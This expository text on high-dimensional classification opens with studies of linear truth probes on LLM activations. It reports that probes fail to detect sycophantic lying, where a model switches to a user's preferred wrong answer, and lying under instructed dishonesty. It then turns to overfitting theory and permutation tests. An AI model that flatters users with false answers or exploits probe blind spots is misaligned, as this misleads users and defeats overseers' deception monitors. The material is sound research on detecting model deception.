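A probe that has learned to recognise truth in general should also work on statements from a different source. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of this. It uses five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. There are 4,000 ethical judgements and about 1,200 examples of each other kind. The false versions vary in wording and don't just add "not".

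Two other sets were meant to be difficult. For *sycophantic lying*, the model first answered science and mathematics questions. It then answered them again after an introduction in which the user claimed to be an expert and stated a preferred answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. In the matching honest cases, the user preferred the answer the model had already given. For the *expectation-inverted* set, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements counted as honest because they met the user's expectation, and true ones counted as lies.

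All the main probes use activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. They had AUCs above 0.95 on held-out examples from the source they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement also worked on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Transfer was more selective on three older sets, in which models lie to achieve a goal. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, the AUC was only about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

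Other studies also found that transfer depends on the data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each task and found that the probes generally failed on the other tasks, with some exceptions. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities, which the study attributes to the definitions' wider range of topics. Probes trained and tested on city statements can score nearly perfectly, as in the RAPTOR experiments, so a high score within one dataset does not reliably predict how well a probe will transfer.

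In 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated versions of similar statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) repeated this kind of test layer by layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on new facts of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, their AUC at layers 4 to 10 was close to zero, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes in the middle layers did well on the negated facts.

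### Were there too few examples?

A probe can fail to transfer for at least three reasons. The training set may have been too small to determine the probe's weights, the probe may have learned a different property that happened to match the labels, or the activations may not encode the intended property linearly.

The most direct test for a shortage of examples is to add more from the same source and see whether accuracy on the other source improves. Gao and colleagues did something similar within single data sets, training probes on six different fractions of the examples while keeping the layer fixed. Across 12 combinations of model, data set and layer, the median correlation between the measured accuracies and a prediction based on high-dimensional theory was 0.90. They chose the regularisation strength that gave the best fit in each case, so this figure somewhat overstates the agreement.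 Still, the result suggests that the number of examples per feature affects real probes much as it affects the invented patients.

The probes of Ying and colleagues had enough examples to work well on new cases from their own source. This doesn't completely rule out a shortage of examples, because a direction that hardly varies in the training statements may vary a lot in sycophantic answers. The training set then provides little information about how much weight the probe should give that direction, as with the voice tremor that no training patient had.

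Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text and then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the same kinds of factual statement in the base and assistant versions from the Llama-3.3-70B family and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the assistant. Both versions had the same number of features, so a high feature-to-example ratio can't explain the difference by itself. However, the result depended partly on regularisation. In two pairs of Qwen models, the probe weights for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth became less similar after the further training only with stronger regularisation.

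Researchers have also compared probes using the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With many features, even two probes for the same property can have a low cosine. In version B of the invented study, the weights that two hospitals estimate from 50 patients each have a cosine of only about 0.17, because most of each weight vector is independent noise. Truth probes for different tasks are often nearly at right angles, but this alone doesn't show that the model represents truth differently in each task.

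Ying and colleagues found the same problem in their probes. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. They replaced it with

cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This ignores differences between the weights in directions where the activations barely vary. The variation was concentrated in fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions, so the correction is large. The new measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUC, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

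That close fit is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If one probe was trained on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, another probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. The measure is good for comparing probes, but it doesn't explain why two of them disagree.

### Did the probe learn the wrong property?

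A shortage of examples adds noise, which pushes the AUC towards 0.5. If the AUC is near zero, the probe must be using a signal that consistently ranks true and false statements in the wrong order. The failure on negated facts at layers 4 to 10 fits this pattern. The probe may have learned whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "capital of France" do. This matches the truth in affirmative statements, but "Paris is not the capital of France" contains the same matching words and is false. If so, training on more affirmative statements would only have reinforced the wrong rule.

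The expectation-inverted set gives weaker evidence of the same problem. A probe trained on it had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so reversing its answers would have given about 0.72. It had evidently learned something related to literal truth, but reversed to fit its unusual labels. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what we want the probe to detect. Someone looking for false statements would not label a true one as a lie just because the prompt asked for dishonesty. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Long and others in which probes followed the answer a model had been instructed to give, even when it was false.

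To find out which property a probe has learned, researchers need examples for which the candidate properties predict different labels. Negated statements, for example, separate truth from matching words. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances four classes of answer in its training set so that features of the answer alone carry no information about the label. It then tests whether a probe trained on one set of questions works on others without further training. If balancing improves transfer while the number of examples stays the same, the original problem was a misleading property and not a small sample.

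### Is the property encoded linearly?

Suppose an early layer has one direction for whether the words match and another for whether the statement contains "not". A statement is true if the words match and there is no "not", or if the words don't match and there is a "not". The four combinations form the corners of a square, with the true statements at two opposite corners and the false ones at the other two. As with the chessboard, no line can separate the true statements from the false ones, even though the two directions together contain enough information to tell whether a statement is true.

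A researcher can test for this by training a probe on affirmative and negated statements together and measuring its accuracy on new ones, since the training score would again be uninformative. If a linear probe stays near chance on new statements despite plenty of examples, and a small neural network does much better, then the layer encodes truth nonlinearly. If both fail, the information may be missing from that layer or may need a more powerful probe. *Excess Separability* notes that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that a linear classifier can't extract the property at that point in the model.

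*Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear probes with neural networks with one hidden layer, using small models trained on artificial sequences of symbols. In one group of models, linear probes scored only 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers. The neural networks scored 0.525 and 0.517, so the restriction to linear probes didn't cause the low scores. For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* cites work from 2026 in which regularised logistic regression detected false answers as well as more complex probes did, and a 2025 study by Liang and Wang in which small neural networks did better.

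Nonlinearity probably doesn't explain why probes trained on ordinary statements fail to detect sycophantic lying. When Ying and colleagues trained linear probes on sycophantic lying itself, the probes had AUCs above 0.95 on held-out sycophantic examples, so a linear classifier can detect it.

### Training on every domain at once

Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well in each domain as the best specialised probe. The combined sets contain roughly 16,000 examples, and each round of cross-validation leaves about four fifths of them for training. A hyperplane could therefore have separated the training examples even with random labels, but the probe also scored highly on held-out examples, so it had found real patterns.

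The probe may not have found one pattern common to all the domains. A probe with 8,192 weights can add together several specialised directions, one for each domain, as long as they don't interfere. It would then work in every domain it was trained on without having learned anything the domains share. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a mixture of this kind, whose specialised parts account for its accuracy. When they added it to the activations of a smaller Llama model, the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions fell slightly, while most of the specialised directions raised it. They also point out that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which could explain why it did badly on purely factual questions.

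They then looked for directions that clearly belong to one domain. After finding a general direction, they removed it from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five general directions all worked across domains. Once they had removed these shared directions, the remaining ones were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

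Finding several general directions is weak evidence that the model has several separate representations of truth. In version B, only one direction separates the classes. Suppose a hospital estimates it from 50 patients, removes the estimate from the data and repeats the process with 50 new patients. The second estimate is at right angles to the first but still classifies about 75 per cent of new patients correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the first. This happens because the first estimate is noisy, so removing it leaves most of the true direction in the data. The specialised directions are stronger evidence, because remnants of a shared direction would also have worked in the other domains.

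A better test of a general probe is to leave a whole domain out of training and use it only for testing. Ying and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Liu and others in which accuracy dropped by about 25 per cent on new data when a probe was trained on a single data set. In the same study, training on more than 40 data sets gave reliable results on unseen tasks. More variety helps because a misleading property is less likely to match the labels in 40 sets than in one. Ying and colleagues warn, however, that even broadly trained probes may miss new forms of deception.

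## When many features do no harm

Classifiers with far more features than examples often work well, which is why Duin stopped teaching Cover's theorem as a warning. Fan and Fan's leukaemia classifier and the truth probes of Ying and colleagues, both discussed earlier, are two examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) that neural networks which can memorise random labels for their training images still classify new images well when trained on the true labels.

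Extra features may do no harm because they are informative. In version B of the invented study, 1,000 features share the difference between the classes equally, and the nearest-mean classifier misclassifies 21 per cent of new patients. Suppose the laboratory keeps the same 50 patients and adds features that are each as informative as any of the first 1,000. The error falls to about 5 per cent with 4,000 features and 0.5 per cent with 10,000, even though the ratio of features to examples rises from 20 to 200.

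Researchers can rarely count on so many equally good features. But several other conditions can also make a large number of features harmless.

### Data with few underlying quantities

Cover's limit of two examples per feature assumes that the examples are in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei drop this assumption and describe the data as a collection of pieces, each possibly lying in its own flat subspace. They define the capacity of a linear classifier as the largest number of examples for which a hyperplane can separate at least half of all labellings, for practically every choice of examples. They prove that the capacity is twice the number of dimensions the smallest piece spans. If each example has five non-zero features, the capacity is ten, whether there are 100 features or a million.

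Even with many features, a perfect training score can be informative if the classifier's capacity is low. A hyperplane through the origin can always separate 50 randomly labelled patients if they have 1,000 unrelated features, but the probability that one can is only about 1 in 2.4 billion if all 1,000 features are weighted sums of the same five quantities.

Suppose, for example, that four quantities determine all the features in a study with five patients from each of two groups. The first two quantities vary in group 1 and are zero in group 2, and the last two do the reverse. The weights on the first two quantities then affect only group 1, and a line through the origin can separate five points in a plane in 10 ways. The same holds for group 2, so a hyperplane can produce 10 × 10 = 100 of the 1,024 possible labellings. Cover's formula gives 260 for ten points in general position in four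 dimensions, and 20 if all ten lie in one plane. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that the true count always lies between two such extremes.

A separating hyperplane can pass through a new patient from group 1 in 2 × 10 = 20 of the 100 cases, so the chance that the patient is ambiguous is 20 per cent. Cover's formula for four dimensions would give 35 per cent. If the study recruited another hundred patients from group 2, the chance would still be 20 per cent, because they don't constrain the weights that matter for group 1. Only the number of examples from the patient's own group matters here. If all the patients belonged to a single piece, Cover's formula would apply with the dimension of that piece in place of d.

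However, the capacity can be misleading because it describes the least favourable sample, in which all the examples come from the smallest piece. Suppose each of 50 patients has five non-zero features out of 1,000, and these mostly differ from patient to patient. The capacity is still ten, but the patients' feature vectors are linearly independent, so a hyperplane can separate them whatever their labels.

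When data lie on a curve, one number fixes each example's position, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But if every stretch of the curve bends through 20 dimensions, the capacity is 40, not 2. T3, which counts flat directions, is therefore a better guide for a linear classifier than the number of underlying quantities.

### Distance between the classes

Whether a problem is learnable depends on where the two classes lie relative to each other, as well as on the features. *Relative Intrinsic Dimensionality Is Intrinsic to Learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two classes that each fill a ball of radius 1. The best boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the centres.

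If the centres are 0.5 apart, this boundary misclassifies 37.5 per cent of points in one dimension, about 20 per cent in ten dimensions and about 0.5 per cent in 100. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any hyperplane through its centre, so a small shift of the centre away from the boundary can put nearly all the points on one side. But if the centres are only 0.05 apart, the error in 100 dimensions is still 40 per cent. If they are at least 2 apart, the balls don't overlap and the error is zero in any dimension. Sutton and colleagues conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for separating two classes.

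The example is more favourable than it looks, because a ball of radius 1 has less variance in each direction as dimensions are added. If the centres stay 0.5 apart, the distance between them in standard deviations therefore grows with the square root of the number of features. This is the same assumption as in the opening calculation, where every new feature was as informative as the old ones. In version B with added noise features, the distance stays at 4 standard deviations and the extra dimensions only do harm.

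Sutton and colleagues turn the idea into a new definition of intrinsic dimension. They choose a centre c, sample two points x and y from the same class, and consider the hyperplane through y at right angles to the line from c to y. If x lies on or beyond this hyperplane with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, the class has intrinsic dimension n (here n is not the number of examples). For a class spread uniformly over a ball centred at c, this is the ball's ordinary dimension. If x and y come from different classes, the same formula defines the *relative intrinsic dimension* of y's class with respect to x's. A high value means that the hyperplane through a typical member of y's class separates that member from nearly all of the other class.

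They then bound the accuracy of a linear classifier that averages the scores from k training examples of class Y. Let p be the probability that a hyperplane based on a single example puts a new member of Y on the correct side, and q the probability that it puts a member of the other class, X, on that side. The classifier recognises a new member of Y with probability at least pᵏ and a new member of X with probability at least (1 − q)ᵏ. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.01, five examples guarantee about 95 per cent accuracy on both classes, however many features there are.

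With 50 examples the guarantee drops to about 60 per cent, although more examples should help. The bounds are meant for very small training sets, and Sutton and colleagues say larger sets need other arguments.

They also used their definition to study what happens when we add products and powers of the original features, as in the earlier example where ten measurements became 66 weights. As the degree of the products rises, points drawn from a ball first become easier to separate from each other. Beyond some degree they become harder to separate, even though the number of features keeps growing.

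Classes can also wind around each other, which makes learning harder even if each class has few underlying quantities (a low intrinsic dimension). In *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) found that the number of examples neural networks needed, on both artificial and real images, depended mainly on how entangled the classes were and secondarily on intrinsic dimension. Raising the intrinsic dimension increased the need for examples only slightly when entanglement was low, but more when it was high.

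### Wide margins

Real measurements contain noise, which spoils exact low-dimensional structure. If 1,000 features are weighted sums of five quantities plus a little independent noise in each, 50 patients are in general position again, and a hyperplane can separate them however they are labelled. For most labellings, though, separation depends on the noise, so the margin is tiny. If we accept only hyperplanes with a wide margin, these labellings no longer count as separable.

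A bound on the margin can then limit how many labelings a linear classifier can fit, as a bound on the number of features does in Cover's theorem. A short proof uses the perceptron algorithm, which starts with all weights at zero. Whenever it misclassifies an example, it adds that example's features to the weights if the example belongs to the positive class, and subtracts them if it belongs to the negative class.

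Suppose every example lies within a distance R of the origin, and some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with margin γ. Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of that hyperplane's weights. Each correction also increases the squared length of the weights by at most R². After M corrections, the weights have moved at least Mγ in the right direction, but their length is at most R√M. So Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore

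M ≤ (R/γ)².

The mathematician Albert Novikoff published this bound in 1962. The number of features doesn't appear in it.

The limit on corrections also limits errors on new patients. Suppose we run the perceptron on 51 patients until it makes no more mistakes. At most (R/γ)² of them trigger a correction. Leaving out any one of the others would have produced the same weights, which classify that patient correctly. A new patient from the same source is equally likely to be any of the 51, so a perceptron trained on the other 50 misclassifies the new one with a probability of at most the average of (R/γ)², divided by 51. If R is 10 and γ is 5, this bound is 4/51, or about 8 per cent, whether there are ten features or a million.

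However, as we saw with data piling, high dimension can itself produce a wide margin. Version A has a margin of 4.4 units, but the patients are about 32 units from the origin, so (R/γ)² is about 52 and the bound on the error exceeds 100 per cent. In version B, the margin of 4.8 units gives a bound of about 86 per cent, which is nearly as useless, even though good classifiers for version B exist.

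With d independent noise features and n patients, the margin γ for random labels is about √(d/n), and the patients' distance R from the origin is about √d. Going from 1,000 features to 100,000 increases both the margin and the distance tenfold, so (R/γ)² stays close to the number of patients. A margin is therefore impressive only if γ/R is well above 1/√n. For 50 patients, 1/√n is 0.14, and γ/R is 0.14 in version A and 0.15 in version B.

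### Fitting wrong labels without harm

A classifier can even reproduce mistakes in its training labels and still do well on new cases. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*.

The nearest-mean classifier can reproduce wrong labels in its training data and still classify new patients accurately. Suppose a study has 10,000 features and 50 patients, the class centres are 20 units apart, and five patients are mislabelled. New patients score on average about 80 towards their true class, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one in a million. For a mislabelled training patient, the class difference also contributes about 80 towards the true class. But that patient's own noise is part of the weights, and it contributes about 10,000/50 = 200 towards the wrong label. The net score is about 120 towards the wrong label, so the classifier reproduces all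 five mistakes.

The noise that the classifier uses to memorise one patient is almost at right angles to every other patient's noise, so it has little effect on predictions for other patients. For memorising to be harmless, the ratio d/n must be large enough to outweigh the class difference for a mislabelled patient. The squared distance from each centre to the midpoint, m², must also be well above √(d/n), or the accumulated noise swamps the signal. Here m² is 100 and √(d/n) is about 14. In version B, m² is 4 and √(d/n) is 4.5, so with five wrong labels the classifier would still fit all 50 training patients but would misclassify about 25 per cent of new ones.

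Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample analysis of interpolating linear classifiers in the overparameterized regime*, proved a result of this kind for the classifier with the largest margin. They assume two clusters with independent noise and a small share of wrong labels. The number of features d must be at least a constant times the larger of n·m² and n² log n, and the squared distance m² must be at least a constant times log n. If new examples are mislabeled at the same rate, the error on them then exceeds that rate by at most exp(−c·m⁴/d), where c is a constant. The theorem guarantees nothing for version B, where m⁴/d is 0.016, and little for the 10,000-feature example, where m⁴/d is 1. Its bound is therefore much looser than the direct calculation.

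For regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) gave conditions in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*. They studied the shortest weight vector that fits every training example exactly. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the data along their principal directions, from largest to smallest. They define two measures of how many directions matter after the first k:

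r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. This means that a few strong directions should dominate the data, while the weak ones should have similar variances and far outnumber the examples. The fit then predicts mainly from the strong directions and spreads the errors in the training data thinly over the weak ones.

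Suppose 50 examples have five directions of variance 1,000 and 5,000 directions of variance 1. The three ratios are then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. With 1,000 directions of equal variance, as within each class of version B, r₀/n is 20, so the first condition fails badly. Benign overfitting can therefore occur with many features, but only if most of them vary little.

In *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) derived the exact margin and test error in the limit where the number of features d and the number of examples n both grow large. They assumed Gaussian features, labels that depend on one weighted sum of those features, and a fixed ratio d/n above the point where the data become separable. Their formulas apply whether the error is low or high, so we can use them to find when a perfect fit is harmful and when it is benign.

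A related pattern is *double descent*, in which test error rises as the number of weights approaches the number of examples and falls again beyond it. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the name in 2019. We saw the fall in version B, where the piling classifier's error drops from 38 per cent with 50 features to 11 per cent with 200. The rise comes with fewer features. If we fit labels of +1 and −1 by least squares, the error grows from about 4 per cent with 10 features to about 20 per cent with 40.

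With 50 features, there are barely enough weights to fit every label, and the exact fit needs extreme weights. With 200, there are many exact fits, and the shortest, the piling classifier, has moderate weights. The second descent doesn't last here, because every added feature is noise.

### The choice of training method

When many hyperplanes fit the training set, the training method determines which one we get. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent on the same kind of data in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. If the data are separable, it gradually approaches the hyperplane with the largest margin. Spectral gradient descent treats the weights as a matrix and rescales each step so that all the directions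 it changes get equal strength. It is an idealised version of Muon, a popular method for training large neural networks.

Each example in their model is a matrix of numbers that combines a signal shared by its class with a perturbation of its own. They call the perturbation a *shortcut* because a classifier can use it to memorise the example's label, although it doesn't help classify new examples. They compare this to images in which one pixel has been altered. The shortcuts share a direction if the altered pixel is always in the same column, and are dispersed if it can be anywhere.

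One simulation used 100 training examples with about 10 billion entries each, and each label had a 45 per cent chance of being wrong. Spectral gradient descent and ordinary gradient descent both fitted all the labels after the first step. When the shortcuts shared a direction, spectral gradient descent classified new examples almost perfectly, while ordinary gradient descent stayed close to chance. When the shortcuts were dispersed, ordinary gradient descent did much better.

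The rescaling explains the reversal. If all the shortcuts share one direction, spectral gradient descent limits that direction to the same strength as the signal. If they occupy 100 directions, it gives each direction that strength, and together they can outweigh the signal.

Longer training can also do harm. Braun and colleagues prove that a single step of the spectral method can fit every wrong label and still generalise well, while further training produces a classifier with much higher test error. The training error is zero at both points, so it can't be used to detect the harm.

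These results come from a stylised linear model with very strong assumptions about the noise. Still, both arrangements had the same number of features, number of examples and training error, while the test results ranged from near chance to near perfect. A researcher therefore cannot tell from those three numbers whether overfitting is benign.

### Cutting off a single point

High dimension makes certain tasks easier, which some researchers call the *blessing of dimensionality*. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) showed that, in high dimension, a simple linear rule can usually separate one random point from all the others in a very large random set. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) extended this result to a much wider range of distributions.

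We first shift the data so that their average is zero and scale them so that they vary equally in every direction. The rule then needs no search, because it uses the features of the chosen point x as its weights. The score of x is its squared length, and the rule separates x from another point y if y's score is at most a fraction α of x's score.

For points in a ball of radius 1, the rule fails to separate x from y only if x falls in a smaller ball of radius at most 1/(2α). In 100 dimensions with α = 0.8, this smaller ball fills at most 4 parts in 10²¹ of the larger ball's volume. We could place 10¹⁸ other points anywhere in the larger ball, and the rule would still separate a random x from all of them with probability over 99 per cent. The same geometry puts nearly every new patient outside the convex hull of the training set.

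For more general distributions, Gorban and colleagues require that regions of extremely small volume don't have a high probability. The guarantee is then weaker, and the number of points it covers grows by at most 5 per cent with each added dimension. Even if the original data are tightly clustered or lie in a plane, shifting each point by a small random amount in every direction is enough to meet the requirement, so noise alone can make single points separable.

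The main application is correcting an AI system's mistakes without retraining it, since retraining is expensive and can introduce new errors. The corrector is a separate classifier that uses the system's inputs and internal signals. If it detects a situation in which the system is known to make a mistake, it replaces the system's answer, and otherwise it does nothing. Because the corrector separates the error from a huge number of other cases, it rarely interferes with correct answers. Gorban and colleagues report using this method to remove false detections from a neural network that finds pedestrians in video, with almost no harm to its other results.

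A rule that recognises one case may not recognise others of the same kind. Suppose we build a rule from one ill patient in version B, with the origin midway between the class centres. That patient scores about 1,000. Other ill patients score about 4 on average and healthy ones about −4, both with a standard deviation of about 32. With the threshold at 500, the rule picks out this patient and practically nobody else, ill or healthy. A rule built the same way would work equally well in version A, where there is no illness to detect. A rule can correct a whole class of errors only if the errors resemble each other, and being able to separate single points doesn't show that they do.

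### What a small sample can confirm

Some of these conditions can be checked with 50 patients. Principal component analysis can show that five directions account for nearly all the variation, and it doesn't need labels, so a laboratory can add unlabelled patients to make the check more reliable. The ratio γ/R is also easy to compute once a program has found the largest margin.

We can estimate the distance between the class centres. In version B, the squared distance between the two class averages is about 96, of which 80 comes from noise. We can estimate this noise from the variation within each class and subtract it, which leaves an estimate of 16 with a standard error of about 4. In version A the estimate would be around zero, so a researcher could usually tell the two versions apart, although the estimate is less precise when the features are correlated.

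Other quantities are harder to estimate. Bartlett and colleagues' conditions involve the individual variances of thousands of weak directions. These can't be estimated from fifty patients, whose data vary in at most 49 directions, though overall sums of the variances are easier to estimate. Sutton and colleagues leave open how to estimate their intrinsic dimension accurately from a sample. With 25 patients in each class, there are 625 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. A relative intrinsic dimension of 20 corresponds to about one failure in two million pairs, so the sample would almost certainly contain no failures and couldn't be used to tell a dimension of 20 from one of 12.

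Entanglement is difficult to measure from a few examples because the classes may wind around each other between the sampled points. A researcher has to assume that the boundary is simple there, or have medical reasons to expect it to be.

The researcher also has to assume that new patients vary in the same directions as the 50 in the study. Having five underlying quantities and a wide margin does not help with a symptom that no training patient had, such as the voice tremor mentioned earlier.

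## How to test whether an easy-looking problem is easy

Ho warned that a fixed training set gives us little information about how much a problem's apparent complexity differs from its true complexity. Researchers can still learn something by reusing the same examples in other ways, and more by collecting new ones.

### Shuffling the labels

In a *label permutation test*, a researcher trains and scores a classifier on the real data. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times, each time after shuffling the labels among the examples. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the run with the real labels. According to *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), a small p-value rejects the hypothesis that the features and labels are independent.

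The test is useless if the score is training accuracy. In version A, a hyperplane separates the 50 patients under the original coin-toss labels and after every reshuffle, so the accuracy is always 100 per cent and the p-value is 1. The same happens in version B, where the classes really differ. The researcher therefore has to score the classifier on held-out patients. In version A, accuracy is then about 50 per cent with both the original and the shuffled labels. In version B, the nearest-mean classifier gets about 78 per cent right in ten-fold cross-validation, which few shuffled runs would match.

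Passing the test shows that the features carry some information about the labels, but possibly very little. With 1,000 test patients, a classifier that is right 55 per cent of the time will usually pass.

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) compares two ways of shuffling. One keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the data used to evaluate it. The other trains a new classifier after each shuffle, which takes longer but can expose leakage. In version A, for example, selecting the ten best features on all 50 patients gave a worthless classifier a cross-validated accuracy of 88 per cent. If every shuffled run repeats the feature selection, those runs also reach about 88 per cent, so the original result no longer looks impressive. If the researcher keeps the same ten features and shuffles afterwards, the shuffled runs reach only about 50 per cent, and the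 worthless classifier wrongly appears to beat chance.

A label-shuffling test can also mislead if the researcher shuffles the wrong units. Suppose each of the 50 patients in version A makes 20 recordings, and the researcher divides the 1,000 recordings at random into a training set and a test set. Recordings of the same voice resemble each other, so a nearest-neighbour rule can label nearly every test recording correctly by copying the label of a training recording from the same patient. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings reduces accuracy to 50 per cent, which makes the real score look highly significant. If the researcher instead shuffles labels between patients, so that all of a patient's recordings share one label, accuracy stays near 100 per cent and the test correctly shows no evidence of a link with the illness.

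Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, recommend this second kind of shuffling for biomedical data, in which thousands of images often come from a few dozen patients, mice or bacterial strains. They first tried it on handwritten digits, using a small neural network that learned to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with about 99 per cent accuracy. But there are 252 ways to assign five of the ten digits to the first class, and about nine in ten of these gave at least as high an accuracy. The network was recognising individual digits, and 0 to 4 had nothing special in common. When they rotated the digits 0 to 4 by 45 degrees to give them a shared property, the p-value (the share of assignments that did at least as well as the real one) fell to 0.008.

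One test used microscope images of ten bacterial strains, five of them resistant to antibiotics. The classifier was 72 per cent accurate at identifying the resistant strains, but it did at least as well on about 31 per cent of arbitrary groupings of the same strains (p = 0.31).

In another of their tests, three neural networks identified resistant *Staphylococcus* from light spectra with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy, and the p-values were 0.8 to 1. Wadduwage and colleagues conclude that the spectra contain no sign of resistance. The result shows that the networks could have reached this accuracy by recognising strains. But the five strains could be grouped in only ten ways, so the p-value could not go below 0.1, and even a perfect marker of resistance would have failed at the usual 5 per cent level.

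A high p-value can also result from a weak classifier. On a task that grouped bacteria by the antibiotic used against them, a simple network had a p-value of 0.105 and an improved one had 0.001. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) warns that permutation tests on cross-validated scores are substantially biased when samples are small and heterogeneous.

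### Learning curves

A *learning curve* shows how the error on held-out examples changes with the size of the training set. The researcher trains the classifier on random subsets of increasing size, tests each one on examples outside the subset, and averages the error over many random splits. If the researcher scales the features or fills in missing values, each step has to use the training subset alone. Otherwise the results for small subsets benefit from data that a small study would not have.

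For the nearest-mean classifier with 1,000 features, the earlier formula gives these curves:

| Training patients | Test error, version A | Test error, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 20 | 50% | 29% |
| 40 | 50% | 23% |
| 100 | 50% | 14% |
| 500 | 50% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 2.5% |

A curve that has levelled off at a low error shows that the classifier works on patients like those in the study, and that adding more such patients would hardly improve it. The error has to be low as well as flat, because the curve in version A is flat from the start. A curve that is still falling, as in version B, is a reason to collect more data.

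With 50 patients, it is hard to tell which of these is true. In version B, the error falls by 6 percentage points between 20 and 40 training patients, but chance alone typically shifts an error rate measured on 50 patients by about as much. Averaging over more random divisions helps only a little, because every division uses the same patients.

A flat curve may also reflect the limits of the method, like that of a linear classifier on the chessboard.

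Some learning curves don't fall steadily. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) reports learning curves for 28 methods on 265 data sets, with 25 repeats for each curve. About 14 per cent of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error rose at some point as the training set grew, or that improvement sped up instead of slowing down. Some neural networks barely improved for a long time and then suddenly got much better, so a curve that looks flat may still fall with more examples.

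For linear discriminant analysis, which is closely related to Fisher's discriminant, 38 per cent of the learning curves were ill-behaved. Yan and colleagues found that the method's error peaks when there are about as many examples as features. In version B, the error of Fisher's discriminant with the pseudo-inverse would fall to about 21 per cent at 550 patients, rise to nearly 50 per cent at 1,000, and fall again to 9 per cent at 2,000. A laboratory that stopped at 900 patients would wrongly conclude that more data increases the error.

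Researchers sometimes draw a learning curve only for the finished model. *Preprocedural CT Radiomic Features of the Basal Ganglia*, a study of brain scans from stroke patients, plans a curve for a two-feature model trained on 20 to 67 patients. Such a curve can show how many patients it takes to estimate two weights, but not how many it takes to find the right two features among all the candidates. If the labels of all 67 patients were used to select the features, the result for 20 patients also depends on the labels of the other 47.

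A learning curve cannot show how a classifier performs on a group that the study never sampled, because the training subsets and the test patients come from the same pool. Suppose the curve levels off at 3 per cent error, but a tenth of future patients belong to a group that the study excluded. If the classifier gets half of those patients wrong, its error on all future patients will be about 8 per cent. Recruiting more patients under the same rules would not reveal this, because the group would still be excluded.

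### Do new examples still add variation?

In *Object Representation, Sample Size, and Data Set Complexity*, Duin and Pękalska (2006) test whether a sample is too small without using a classifier. If a sample covers a class densely, a new member of that class should closely resemble one already in the sample. They describe each example by its distances to all the others and propose eight criteria, which they track as the sample grows.

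One criterion is the number of principal components per example, as in T3, but computed from these lists of distances instead of the original features. When new examples mostly repeat old ones, the number of components stops growing and the ratio falls towards zero. Another is the number of examples needed to define a boundary around a single class. If this number keeps rising, new examples are still turning up at the edge of the class. A third is the skewness of the distances. In a well-covered class, each new example adds many small distances, and the skewness stabilizes.

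On artificial Gaussian data with 5 or 10 features, about 100 examples were enough by these criteria. With hundreds of features, even 500 were too few. Duin and Pękalska then examined six real data sets:

| Data set | Examples per class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 1,000 | well sampled |
| All ten handwritten digits | 200 | some classes undersampled |
| Heart disease | 139 and 164 | undersampled |
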